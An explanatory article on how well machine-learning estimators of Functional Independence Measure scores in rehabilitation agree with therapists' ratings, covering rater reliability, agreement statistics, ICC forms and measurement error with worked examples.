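# Validity and reliability of machine-learning estimates of functional scores in rehabilitation

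## Functional scales and the software that estimates them

The Functional Independence Measure (FIM) is an 18-item scale on which rehabilitation staff rate how much help a patient needs with everyday activities, such as eating, dressing, climbing stairs and remembering. Staff score each item in whole numbers from 1 (total assistance) to 7 (complete independence), so totals range from 18 to 126. Hospitals use FIM scores to plan discharges, to track recovery after strokes, fractures and brain injuries, and to compare their results with those of other hospitals. Some insurers use them to set payments. Over the past decade or so, researchers have built software, called estimators, that works out a patient's current score on the FIM or a similar scale from video, body-worn motion sensors or clinical notes. Most estimators use machine learning, which means they derive their rules from examples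 instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

A task force of two American professional bodies in rehabilitation medicine developed the Functional Independence Measure (FIM) in the mid-1980s to measure the burden of care, meaning how much work a patient's disability makes for other people. *Comparing the Functional Independence Measure and the interRAI/MDS* (Glenny and Stolee, 2009) describes how the group reviewed 36 existing instruments and based the FIM on the Barthel Index, a shorter scale of daily activities in use since the 1950s. In response to comments from clinicians of many professions who tried a draft on inpatients, the group added two items and increased the number of answer levels from four to seven.

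In January 2002, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began using FIM ratings to sort rehabilitation inpatients into payment groups. According to CMS's *IRF-PAI Training Manual* (2012), diagnosis alone had explained little of the cost of a stay, whereas groups based on function explained 50% of patient costs. CMS stopped collecting the FIM items on 1 October 2019, saying this would reduce the burden on hospitals (CMS, 2019).

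In Japan, the scores still affect what convalescent wards are paid. *回復期リハビリテーション病棟入院料等の評価体系及び要件の見直し* sets out the 2026 fee rules for these wards, which take patients after acute care and prepare them for home. A ward earns the highest daily rate only if at least 35% of its new patients are severe cases, and one way for a patient to count as severe is to have a FIM total between 21 and 55.

### What a rating records

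Thirteen of the items are motor. Six concern self-care (eating, grooming, bathing, dressing the upper body, dressing the lower body, toileting), two concern bladder and bowel management, three concern transfers (to a bed, chair or wheelchair; to a toilet; to a tub or shower), and two concern locomotion (walking or wheelchair use, and stairs). The five cognitive items are comprehension, expression, social interaction, problem solving and memory. The motor total ranges from 13 to 91 and the cognitive total from 5 to 35.

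The seven levels have nearly the same wording in the American manual and in the UK FIM+FAM Users Group's *The UK FIM+FAM (Functional Assessment Measure)* (2012), the handbook for a British version with twelve extra items.

| Level | Name | General meaning | Eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Complete independence | No helper and no device; safe and reasonably quick | Cuts meat, opens containers, drinks from an ordinary cup |
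| 6 | Modified independence | No helper, but a device, extra time or a safety concern | Uses a rocking knife, or eats slowly |
| 5 | Supervision or setup | A helper stands by, prompts, or prepares equipment | Someone else cuts the meat or butters the bread |
| 4 | Minimal assistance | Patient does at least 75% of the work | Needs occasional help to get food onto the fork |
| 3 | Moderate assistance | Patient does 50–74% | Needs some help with every mouthful |
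| 2 | Maximal assistance | Patient does 25–49% | Helper loads the fork, guides the hand and places the food |
| 1 | Total assistance | Patient does less than 25% | Helper feeds the patient |

A rater reaches the score through a decision tree, first deciding whether the patient needs any help. If not, the score is 6 or 7. If so, it is 5 or lower, even if the helper never touches the patient. The line between 5 and 6 therefore separates people who can be alone during an activity from people who cannot, and clinicians treat it as the threshold of independence. *Characteristics of Subacute Stroke Patients Who Achieve Earlier Independence in Real-Life Walking* (2025), for instance, defined independent walking as a FIM walking score of 6 or more. Patients had to get out of bed, open the door and get past others in the corridor, during the day, at night and on waking. A Japanese draft of January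 2026, *リハビリテーション実績指数の算出方法及び除外対象患者等の見直し*, would tie payment to the same threshold by adding a point to a ward's performance index whenever a patient's walking or toileting score rises from 5 or below to 6 or above.

This boundary is hard for software to judge because two patients may look the same on camera as they cross a room and differ only in whether a nurse has good reason to stand nearby.

Raters score what the patient does in daily life (performance), not what the patient could do under good conditions (capacity). The UK FIM+FAM Users Group gives the example of a man who can eat on his own with a thick-handled curved fork but prefers to struggle with a normal one, and usually has help to finish his plate. He scores 4. Where function varies over the day, CMS told raters to record the lowest level, reasoning that a patient who manages in the therapy gym but fails on the ward at night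 has not mastered the activity. The admission rating covers three calendar days, and raters may draw on the medical record, colleagues and relatives as well as their own observation, so they can use much more evidence than a single filmed attempt provides.

The scores are also ordinal, meaning that they rank patients but the steps between them may not be equal. Strokengine, an online guide to stroke assessments, warns that the summed score looks like a continuous scale although the intervals differ in difficulty. A gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to the total as a gain from 5 to 6, but only the gain from 5 to 6 means the patient no longer needs a helper.

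Four other scales come up repeatedly in research on automated scoring:

- The Fugl-Meyer Assessment grades motor impairment after stroke, and its upper-limb section covers the arm, wrist and hand.
- The Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) grades how well a patient grasps, grips, pinches and moves objects.
- The Modified Ashworth Scale grades how strongly a muscle resists when an examiner moves the limb, a sign of spasticity.
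- The Barthel Index, the FIM's ancestor, grades independence in ten daily activities.

The Barthel Index measures much the same thing as the FIM. The other three scales assess the body or the quality of a movement, which a camera or sensor can register more directly than a need for help, so good results on them do not necessarily apply to the FIM.

### Why hospitals want automated estimates

According to Strokengine, a FIM assessment takes 30 to 45 minutes to administer and score and requires a trained, certified evaluator. One full round on a ward of 40 patients would take 20 to 30 hours of staff time. Japan's convalescent wards must measure daily function at least every two weeks, preferably with the FIM, and under the 2026 rules all but the lowest-paid type of ward must hold annual training in FIM scoring. *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation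 Notes* (Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues, 2026) points out that many wards rate patients only as often as required. Two weeks is a long gap when a patient is recovering quickly.

In their own data, therapists at one Japanese hospital wrote 164,039 notes over five years on 842 older patients with strokes or fractures. Only about 9,500 of the notes, or 6%, were written on a day when the patient also had a FIM rating. On the other days, someone observed how the patient moved, dressed or spoke and wrote it down, but nobody scored it. An estimator that could score these notes would give hospitals a much more detailed record of recovery while taking little staff time.

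### Estimating a present score and predicting a future one

Researchers often use the word "predict" for three different tasks.

Some software estimates a patient's current score from movement. *Deep Learning Predicts Postoperative Mobility, Activities of Daily Living, and Discharge Destination* (2025) used a single motion sensor on the lower back to estimate the Barthel Index of older patients after surgery. The estimates accounted for 70% of the variation in the scores. Despite the word "Predicts" in the title, this part of the work is automated assessment of current function. *Using Wearable Inertial Sensors to Estimate Clinical Scores of Upper Limb Movement* (Werner, Schönhammer and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to the arm, estimating ARAT scores.

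Another approach is to estimate a patient's current score from therapy notes. Nishiyama and colleagues gave a language model one note at a time, asked it for a score on each FIM item, and compared the answers with ratings of the same patient on the same day. These estimates are limited by what the note's writer observed and chose to record.

Prediction in the strict sense concerns a future score. *Time-updated Prediction of Discharge Functional Independence in Patients with Stroke* (2026) predicted independence at discharge for 104 stroke patients with low admission scores, first at admission and again three weeks later.

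A prediction of a patient's discharge score can be wrong because of later events that no measurement at admission could have revealed. For example, a patient who catches pneumonia in the fifth week may leave hospital with a far lower score than expected. An estimate of today's score cannot be wrong for that reason. A prediction has to be more accurate than what a clinician could work out from the admission score, the diagnosis and the patient's age, while an estimate has to be more accurate than assuming that the last recorded score still holds.

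*Predicting Functional Independence Measure Scores during Rehabilitation with Wearable Inertial Sensors* (Sprint, Cook and colleagues, 2015) is an early and much-cited study of 20 inpatients, with an average age of nearly 72, at an American rehabilitation hospital. The patients wore motion sensors while they completed a circuit of walking, rising from a chair and getting into a vehicle, twice, a week apart, in the middle of their stay. From the sensor signals, the researchers computed features such as walking speed, symmetry and smoothness, and how much each had changed between the two sessions. They combined these with information from the admission record and trained several kinds of model to predict each patient's FIM scores at discharge. They tested the models by predicting each patient's score with a model trained only on the other patients. Correlations with the actual discharge motor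 score reached 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

The 0.97 was achieved with sensor data and clinical information combined, so it can't be credited to the sensors alone. The admission record included the patient's FIM scores on arrival, and models that used only the clinical information already predicted discharge scores well. Adding the sensors improved the predictions, but the 0.97 is the best result among several models tested on 20 people. *Wearable Sensor Data and Medical Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Sprint, 2015), a conference talk on the same work, listed the records of 4,936 further patients as additional training material, so the training data were not limited to those 20 people. Timing may also have helped, since measurements from the middle of a stay are closer to discharge than those from admission.

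According to *Predicting and Monitoring Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Outcomes Using Clinical and Wearable Sensor Data* (2021), sensor data are worth collecting to predict outcomes only if the predictions are better than those clinicians can make from information they routinely have. There seems to be demand for good predictions. Six of the seven physical therapists Sprint interviewed said they would use mid-stay FIM predictions for their patients.

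### Validity, reliability and test data

Suppose a ward films 60 patients walking down a corridor, and a therapist gives each a FIM walking score on the same day. The therapist's rating is the reference score, against which the developers will check the software. They give the learning program the clips and scores of 40 patients, the training set, and it adjusts itself until its outputs are close to the therapist's scores. The other 20 patients, whose clips are not used in training, form the test set. Only the results on the test set count as evidence, because a program can do very well on its training clips by memorising them.

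Suppose the program has in effect learned to measure walking speed. If the ward films the same patients again the next morning, the program will rank them much as it did before. It has high reliability, the degree to which a score separates patients from one another despite measurement error. But one man in the test set walks briskly and needs a nurse beside him because he keeps forgetting that he cannot turn safely. His reference score is 5, and the program gives him a 7. The program has poor validity for patients like him, where validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure.

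To be reliable, the program must distinguish between patients as well as score them consistently. If it gave every patient a 4, its scores would be perfectly consistent but would not show which patients function better than others.

Estimates can correlate perfectly with reference scores and still all be wrong. If five test patients have reference scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the program returns 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1, but every estimate is one point too high. The patient with a reference score of 5, who needs supervision, appears to need no helper. The reference scores may also be wrong, since a second therapist might have rated some of these patients differently.

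Anyone evaluating an estimator therefore has several questions to answer, and the later ones make little sense without the earlier:

- How closely do therapists agree with one another? Errors in the reference scores limit the agreement that any software can show.
- Do the estimates match total scores, and do they pick up a real change in a patient?
- Do they match on single items and at every level, including rare levels and the step from 5 to 6?
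- What can an estimator observe in video, sensor signals or notes, and how often does it return no score at all?
- How many different patients stand behind the result, and did recordings of the same person end up in both the training set and the test set?
- Does the accuracy hold in a hospital that played no part in building the software, and for patients unlike those in the training set?
- What happens to patients when staff act on the estimates, including the wrong ones?

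## How well therapists agree with one another

Most of the evidence on whether two raters give a patient the same FIM score dates from the 1990s. *Interrater reliability of the 7-level functional independence measure (FIM)* (Hamilton, Laughlin and colleagues, 1994) analysed ratings of 1,018 patients by clinicians at 89 American rehabilitation hospitals. All the hospitals had recently joined the Uniform Data System for Medical Rehabilitation, a national database of FIM scores. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, was 0.96 for the total score, 0.96 for the motor items together and 0.91 for the cognitive items together.

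For single items, the researchers used unweighted kappa, which measures how often two raters give exactly the same score, corrected for chance matches. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.53 for memory to 0.66 for stairs. Agreement was better on both measures at the 24 hospitals that had met the database's own reliability standards, and the researchers concluded that the FIM is reliable when trained and tested clinicians use it.

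Part of the drop from 0.96 to 0.53 comes from the change of statistic. Unweighted kappa penalizes a one-point disagreement as much as a six-point one, whereas a one-point difference barely lowers an ICC. Ottenbacher, Hsu and colleagues (1996), in *The reliability of the functional independence measure*, avoided much of this problem by converting 221 published coefficients, from 11 studies with 1,568 patients in all, to a common scale. The median agreement between raters was 0.95 for the total score, but medians for single items ranged from 0.90 for toilet transfers to 0.61 for comprehension. Agreement on groups of items followed a similar pattern, falling from 0.95 for self-care to 0.78 for social cognition. Two of the four authors, Granger and Fiedler, had also worked on the 1994 study.

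In *Instrumento de evaluación funcional de discapacidad en Rehabilitación*, Paolinelli and colleagues (2001) compared trained with untrained raters on 40 patients. Agreement was high on physical items and low on cognitive ones, but training significantly improved agreement on communication and cognition.

Few recent studies measure agreement between raters. SCIRE Project's *Functional Independence Measure (FIM)*, an online summary for people who treat spinal cord injuries, cites reliability studies from 1993 to 2006. *Assessment of the measurement properties of the Brazilian versions* (2019) reports an ICC of 0.95 between raters in intensive care, but for only two motor items.

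### Why a reliable total can hide unreliable items

The total score is the sum of 18 ratings, and the errors in those ratings partly cancel. If one rater gives a patient 5 for eating and 3 for memory, and another gives 3 and 5, their sums are the same even though they disagree by two points on each item. Real differences between patients mostly add up, because someone who needs a lot of help with dressing usually needs help with bathing and transfers too.

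A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. If each of the 18 items has a variance of 1 and a reliability of only 0.61, the lowest median in the review by Ottenbacher and colleagues, then 0.61 of its variance is real and 0.39 is error. If the errors on different items are independent, the error variance of the total is 18 × 0.39, or about 7. If patients' real scores on any two items correlate at 0.5, the real variance of the total is 0.61 × (18 + 18 × 17 × 0.5), or about 104. The total then has a reliability of 104 / (104 + 7), or 0.94. Because 18 items of mediocre reliability can produce a total with excellent reliability, a developer whose software reports item scores cannot cite the reliability of the total in support of them.

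Agreement on the total score can be high overall even when therapists disagree widely about individual patients. In *Monitoring recovery by physical therapists using the FIM scale during rehabilitation programs* (Russo, Felzani and colleagues, 2013), five experienced physical therapists at an Italian hospital rated 50 patients twice, about 24 hours apart. For 40 of the patients, the two ratings came from different therapists, who did not see each other's scores. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.87 for the total. Unweighted kappa was 0.18 for exact agreement and passed 0.8 only when the researchers counted differences of up to 20 points as agreement. One patient's two totals were 40 points apart. The patients' scores covered the whole range of the scale, and across such a wide range raters can be 20 points apart and still put most patients in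 roughly the right order.

Therapists in this study agreed more on comprehension, a cognitive item, than on walking or wheelchair use. Weighted kappa was 0.84 for comprehension and 0.60 for walking or wheelchair use, although with 40 patients the walking figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80.

### Ratings from two hospitals, and ratings from notes

Agreement falls when the second rating comes from another institution. Segal (1993), in *Interinstitutional agreement of individual Functional Independence Measure (FIM) items*, compared the scores 57 patients with spinal cord injuries received when they left one rehabilitation centre and when they entered another, within six days. The reliability of the total score was 0.83. Scores were significantly higher at the first centre on most self-care items and at the second on social cognition, so neither centre was uniformly stricter.

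In *Agreement of functional independence measure item scores in patients transferred*, Kohler, Dickson and colleagues (2009) compared the scores that two rehabilitation units gave to 143 patients who moved between them. Staff had recorded these scores routinely, without knowing that anyone would compare them. On average, only 54% of the pairs matched for a given item, and weighted kappa was generally no better than fair. On just over half of the items, the two units' scores differed systematically. The researchers suggest several causes, including incomplete training, careless scoring, the large number of staff involved, real changes in the patients, and patients managing differently in different places. Most hospitals that train an estimator will use routine scores like these, so the figures of 0.95 and 0.96 are probably too optimistic for them.

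Some raters never see the patient. Kohler (2013), in *Can the ICF Be Used as a Rehabilitation Outcome Measure?*, had two certified raters score 100 patients from their clinical notes alone. About three months later, one rater, who was the hospital's FIM trainer, scored the files again. The unweighted kappas for some of the items were:

| Item | Two different raters | Same rater, three months apart |
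|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Walking | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Toilet transfer | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Upper-body dressing | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Memory | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Problem solving | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Bladder management | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly all patients get the same score. For expression, it was 0.12 although the raters matched 77% of the time. That cannot explain the disagreement on upper-body dressing, where the two raters matched only half the time even though the trainer's own scores barely changed in three months. The trainer seems to have read the notes in a consistent way that the other rater did not share. The exception was bladder management, where the trainer matched their own earlier score in only 31% of cases. Kohler's explanation is that the notes may not contain enough information to score it, and an estimator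 that reads notes faces the same gaps.

### The limit that rater error sets

Errors in the reference scores put a ceiling on how well any estimator can appear to do. Write the recorded score X as the patient's true score T plus an error E that has nothing to do with T. The reliability of the recorded score, r, is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Now suppose an estimator returns T exactly for every patient. Its covariance with X equals the variance of T, because the error part contributes nothing. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

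correlation(T, X) = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(X)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √r

An estimator that made no mistakes at all would therefore correlate with the recorded comprehension scores at only √0.61, or 0.78. The ceiling rises if researchers average two independent ratings of each patient, because the average has a reliability of 2r / (1 + r). With the medians from Ottenbacher and colleagues, the ceilings are:

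| Score | Reliability of one rating | Ceiling with one rating | Ceiling with the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Social cognition items together | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Toilet transfer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FIM total | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If a second therapist made errors of the same size as the first, their scores would correlate at r, which is 0.61 for comprehension. If an estimator's scores correlated with the first therapist's at 0.70, and its errors were independent of that therapist's, it would track patients' comprehension better than the second therapist, even though 0.70 would look poor to a reader used to correlations of 0.9.

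These ceilings are only guides, since r depends on the raters and on how much the patients differ from one another. The ceiling would be lower in a hospital where staff scored as inconsistently as those at the two units Kohler and colleagues studied. The formula works only for correlations, so it can't be used with the kappas above.

A model can exceed the ceiling if the rater's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a therapist gives a 5 to anyone who uses a walking frame, even patients who walk safely alone and should get a 6. Software that can detect the frame will learn this rule. If the same therapist also scored the test patients, repeating the mistake will count as a correct answer. The ceiling then depends on how consistently that therapist scores, and the right-hand column of Kohler's results suggests that this consistency can be very high. With several raters, software may also learn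 how strict each one is if something in the recording, such as the room or a turn of phrase in the notes, identifies the rater.

Shared information has a similar effect. If a therapist wrongly believes that a patient can dress without help, records this in the notes and scores the patient accordingly, software that reads the notes will make the same error and appear to be right. The best way to check for learned habits is to test the software against raters who supplied none of the training scores. Those raters must also gather their own evidence, or they may repeat mistakes in the notes.

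### Capacity and performance

Two raters can also disagree without either being wrong if one sees the patient's capacity and the other sees everyday performance. Gloor, Josse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring of Upper-Limb Functional Movements After Stroke* that some stroke survivors have good capacity in the clinic but underuse the affected arm elsewhere.

The same gap can appear within one hospital in less than a day. At ten in the morning, a woman stands up from a firm, raised bed in the therapy gym with a therapist's hand on her back and does nearly all the work herself, so the therapist scores her a 4. At three the next morning, she is tired, the ward mattress is low and soft, and a nurse does most of the lifting, so the nurse scores her a 2. Both have described her accurately, but the FIM records performance and takes the lower level when function varies, so her score is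 2.

An estimator given only the therapy session would score her 4. Nishiyama and colleagues think this may have happened in their study, where nurses and therapists based the reference scores mainly on what patients did on the ward, while the notes described therapy sessions. The software tended to overrate the patients who needed the most help. The data cannot distinguish this explanation from another possible one, which is that imperfect estimates tend to drift towards the middle of a scale, raising low scores whatever the setting.

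Video of set exercises raises the same difficulty. *Movement-Specific Analysis for FIM Score Classification Using Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025) estimates transfer and locomotion scores from simple exercises that differ from the activities the FIM rates. This saves patients and staff a lot of effort, but exercises done on request show capacity, so the accuracy of the estimates is limited by how closely capacity correlates with performance. Suppose the two correlated at 0.90 (an invented figure) and the recorded scores had a reliability of 0.90. Then a perfect measurement of capacity would correlate with the recorded scores at 0.90 × √0.90, or about 0.85, as long as the rating errors were unrelated to capacity. Better rater training could raise this to 0.90 at most.

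Researchers can design a study to separate differences between raters from differences between settings. In *Reliability of an interview approach to the Functional Independence Measure* (2001), Daving and colleagues sent two raters to interview 63 stroke survivors at home. Both raters heard the same answers and scored them independently. Within a week, two other raters repeated the interview in a clinic. Disagreement between raters at the same interview can come only from the raters, whereas disagreement between the home and clinic scores may also reflect the setting or the days between interviews.

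### The circularity objection

Software that agrees with flawed human ratings reproduces their flaws, so a high agreement figure partly reflects how closely the software copies them. The problem extends well beyond the FIM. For example, most models that grade spasticity learn from the Modified Ashworth Scale, but Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* that raters agree poorly on it.

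The objection is weaker for random errors. When software learns from thousands of ratings by many therapists, their random errors tend to average out, and its estimates may be closer to the truth than any one therapist's scores. But the software will also learn any errors that the therapists share, for example if the staff of a hospital routinely overrate the comprehension of quiet, polite patients, or if payment rules push scores in one direction.

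Matching the scale is arguably the right aim when the scale itself guides care. Japan's fee rules, for instance, use FIM totals to help decide which patients count as severe, and a purer measure of independence that disagreed with the FIM would be no use for that purpose. A ward needs the score that a careful, trained rater would give by following the manual.

This is a good defence of software that fills in missing FIM scores. It does not support a claim that software is more objective or more sensitive than therapists, because if accuracy is measured by agreement with therapists, every improvement on their judgement counts as an error. That claim needs evidence from outside the scale. The FIM's developers set out to measure the burden of care, and SCIRE Project notes that higher scores go with fewer hours of care, so researchers could time the help that patients receive and see whether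 it correlates better with the software's scores or the therapists'. Outside evidence often depends on human judgement too. When people labelled videos of arm movements for Gloor and colleagues, they reached 90% consensus on whether a movement was functional but only 79% on which of six kinds it was.

The reply also fails when a scale loses its official role. In the United States, Medicare now uses a set of items called Section GG instead of the FIM. *Characterizing Standardized Functional Data at Inpatient Rehabilitation Facilities* compared the two scales in 408,491 patients whom clinicians had scored on both in 2017. An American hospital that used a FIM estimator today would first have to show that its scores correspond to Section GG scores.

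### Blinded double rating

Researchers need at least two independent ratings of each test patient to tell the software's errors apart from the therapists'. The raters should have passed FIM training, and they should assess the same days with access to the same evidence. No rater should see another's score or the software's estimate. A therapist hesitating between 4 and 5 who sees a 5 on the screen will probably write 5, and the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the software is accurate.

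It is better to have more than two raters, because one person's habits can dominate the result when there are only two. Russo and colleagues used all 25 possible pairings of five therapists as first and second rater, including each therapist paired with themselves. This let them measure both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency in the same study, though only ten patients had both ratings from the same person.

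Video makes double rating easier for some scales. In *Interrater reliability of the Fugl-Meyer Motor assessment in stroke patients* (2024), a physical therapist and a physician independently scored the same films of 50 people three months after a stroke, and the ICC for the total score was 0.98. Because both watched the same performance, any disagreement came from the raters rather than from day-to-day changes in the patient. A single film is enough for the Fugl-Meyer, which grades movements in one examination, but not for a FIM rating that draws on three days of ward life.

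Researchers should also keep disagreements between raters in the data. In *Rates and temporal onset of mental health disorders during inpatient rehabilitation* (2025), FIM scores came from patients' charts and two authors checked them by consensus. This is reasonable when the aim is to describe a group of patients, but a consensus score hides how far apart the raters originally were. Leaving out disputed patients is worse, because it removes the hard cases and makes both the therapists and the software look better than they are. If a study needs one final score, a third rater can settle it, provided the two original ratings are kept.

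Nishiyama and colleagues had no independent second ratings. In 21 instances, the hospital's records held two different scores for the same patient, item and date, and they excluded these because they could not tell which was right. They also had no human scores based on the notes alone, which would have shown whether the software misread the notes or the notes lacked the information. A complete design would include both independent second ratings and human scores based on the notes alone.

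### The interchangeability test

With two ratings per patient, researchers can ask whether the software and a therapist disagree more than two therapists do. If not, the software could stand in for the second therapist. Here is how the calculation works for a single item, with five invented patients:

| Patient | Therapist A | Therapist B | Software | Gap between therapists | Average gap between software and therapists |
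|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The software differs from the therapists by 0.6 points on average, and the therapists differ from each other by 0.8. A real study would need far more than five patients, and the researchers would decide in advance how much extra disagreement they could tolerate, such as 0.2 points. They would then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two means by repeatedly resampling the patients, and would call the software interchangeable with a therapist only if the whole interval lay below 0.2.

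The test accounts for rater error, which a plain comparison with one therapist does not, but it isn't especially demanding because the software only has to be as accurate as one therapist. Suppose each therapist's random errors have variance s² and the software's have variance t². The average squared gap is then 2s² between two therapists and s² + t² between the software and a therapist, so the software passes whenever t² is no larger than s². If the software also scores everyone too high or too low by an amount b, its average squared gap with a therapist rises to s² + t² + b², which makes the test harder to pass.

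The test is easier to pass when the therapists agree poorly with each other. On problem solving, the two raters in Kohler's study agreed barely more than expected by chance, so bad software could pass by being no worse than they were. Researchers should therefore report how well the therapists agreed alongside the test result. They should also analyze severe and mild patients separately. In the table, the software rates patient 4, who needs a lot of help, one point above one therapist and two points above the other. It still passes on average because it does well on the four patients who need less help.

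## Agreement on total scores and on change

Many studies of estimators report a correlation as their main result. A correlation can be high even when an estimator scores everyone too high or when its errors vary along the scale. For example, if an estimator adds 30 to half of each patient's true FIM total, a patient whose true total is 40 gets 50, and a patient at 120 gets 90. The correlation is 1, but only patients whose true total is 60 get the right score.

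This estimator also underestimates change. If a patient improves from 60 to 100, the estimate rises only from 60 to 80, and the ward's therapy looks half as effective as it was. A constant error does less harm here, since an estimator that scores every patient 10 points too high still gives the correct gain.

*Digital biomarkers derived from wearable sensors in neurorehabilitation* (2026), a review, cites a study in which walking speed measured by a sensor correlated with clinical walking tests at 0.81 or more. That correlation would be the same if the sensor overestimated everyone's speed by 20%. Another study in the review found an ICC of at least 0.94 between sensor and stopwatch speeds, which is better evidence that a clinician can use the sensor's readings without adjustment.

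### Bias and limits of agreement

In the 1980s, the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised a method that works directly with the differences between two measurements. Here it is for the FIM totals of eight invented patients:

| Patient | Therapist | Estimator | Difference | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 50 | +8 | 46 |
| 2 | 55 | 58 | +3 | 56.5 |
| 3 | 63 | 70 | +7 | 66.5 |
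| 4 | 71 | 69 | −2 | 70 |
| 5 | 84 | 87 | +3 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 92 | 90 | −2 | 91 |
| 7 | 105 | 101 | −4 | 103 |
| 8 | 118 | 113 | −5 | 115.5 |

Subtract the therapist's score from the estimate for each patient. The average of the differences is the bias, here +1 point. The standard deviation of the differences, which describes how widely they scatter around that average, is 5.0 points. The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations:

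1 − 1.96 × 5.0 = −8.7 and 1 + 1.96 × 5.0 = +10.7 (using the unrounded standard deviation)

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of similar patients will have an estimate between 8.7 points below and 10.7 points above the therapist's score. Whether that is close enough depends on how the ward will use the score, so researchers should choose an acceptable range before they see the results.

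The last step is to plot each difference against the mean of the two scores. Plotting against the therapist's score alone can create a false slope, because the therapist's errors would appear on both axes. In this example, the plot slopes downwards because the estimator scores dependent patients too high and independent ones too low. These errors nearly cancel in the overall bias. A straight line through the differences runs from about +7 for the weakest patient to about −5 for the strongest, so a single pair of limits of agreement fits neither patient well.

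The correlation in this table is 0.99, but using the estimate would still change patient 2's classification under Japan's fee rules. The therapist's total of 55 is low enough to count as severe, while the estimate of 58 is too high.

Limits of agreement are uncertain in small samples. With eight patients, each limit could be off by about 7 points in either direction. With 100 patients and the same scatter, the margin would be about 2 points.

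### Two forms of the intraclass correlation

An ICC divides the variation in a set of scores into parts. One part comes from real differences between patients (P), one from systematic differences between the methods or raters (M), and the rest from random error (E). Researchers then choose between two ratios:

consistency ICC = P / (P + E)

absolute-agreement ICC = P / (P + M + E)

The consistency ICC leaves out M, so it doesn't fall when a rater or program scores everyone too high by the same amount. Suppose P is 600, E is 25, and an estimator scores every patient 10 points higher than the therapist does, apart from random error. The 10-point difference between their averages makes M equal to 10² / 2, or 50. The consistency ICC is then 600 / 625, or 0.96, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 600 / 675, or 0.89.

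An estimator that halves the true score and adds 30 correlates perfectly with the true score, but both forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) are below 1. For patients with a mean total of 80 and a standard deviation of 25, the consistency ICC is 0.80 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.71.

Evaluating software meant to replace a therapist's scoring requires the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The consistency form is enough if the ward only wants to rank patients, or if the same software makes every measurement and staff look only at change. Papers often identify the form by a code. For a single measurement per method, ICC(2,1) usually means absolute agreement and ICC(3,1) means consistency.

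Either ICC rises when patients differ more from one another, even if the errors stay the same size. If the error variance is 25 and the real variance between patients is 600, the consistency ICC is 600 / 625, or 0.96. On a ward where all the patients have similar hip fractures and the real variance is only 100, the same errors give an ICC of 100 / 125, or 0.80. If the real variance is 25, the ICC falls to 0.50. A developer can therefore raise the ICC by recruiting both bedridden patients and patients who are nearly ready to go home. The ICC of 0.96 that Hamilton and colleagues found for therapists also came from a varied group, drawn from 89 hospitals.

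### Measurement error in FIM points

The standard error of measurement turns an ICC into an error in points. Since reliability is the share of the recorded variance that is real, the error variance is the remaining share, SD² × (1 − ICC), where SD is the standard deviation of the recorded scores. Taking the square root gives:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC)

With an SD of 25 and an ICC of 0.96, the standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − ICC), is 25 × √0.04, or 5 FIM points. If therapists' ratings have an error of this size, even an estimator that returned every true score exactly would have limits of agreement of about ±10 points (±1.96 × 5) against a single therapist.

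A change involves two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the error in the change has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or 7.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the minimal detectable change at 95% confidence:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 5 = 13.9, or about 14 FIM points

A patient who has not changed will show a difference larger than 13.9 points in only about one pair of measurements in 20. A rise from 70 to 80 between two measurements is below this threshold, so it may well be real, but it could also be error. The average change in a group is much more certain, because random errors tend to cancel. For 50 patients, the threshold is 13.9 / √50, or about 2 points.

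The SD and the ICC must come from the same patients. On the hip-fracture ward, the recorded scores have an SD of √125, or 11.2. Combining this SD with the ICC of 0.96 from the more varied group gives an error of 2.2 points and a minimal detectable change of 6. The true figures are still 5 and 14, because the errors are the same size in both groups.

The calculation also assumes that the same method produces both scores. If a therapist rates a patient at admission, but the discharge score comes from software that overrates everyone by 10 points, a patient who has not improved will appear to have gained 10 points.

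### Changes that matter to patients

A detectable change may still be too small to matter. The minimal clinically important difference is the smallest change that patients or clinicians consider important. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing changes in scores with an outside judgement, called an anchor, such as patients' reports of how much better they feel. Minimal detectable change is based only on measurement error, so *A Scoping Review of Minimal Important Change and Minimal Detectable Change* (Nakazono, Amano and colleagues, 2025) recommends considering both.

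*Determination of the minimal clinically important difference in the FIM instrument* (Beninato, Gill-Body and colleagues, 2006) set out to find this threshold for people who have had a stroke.

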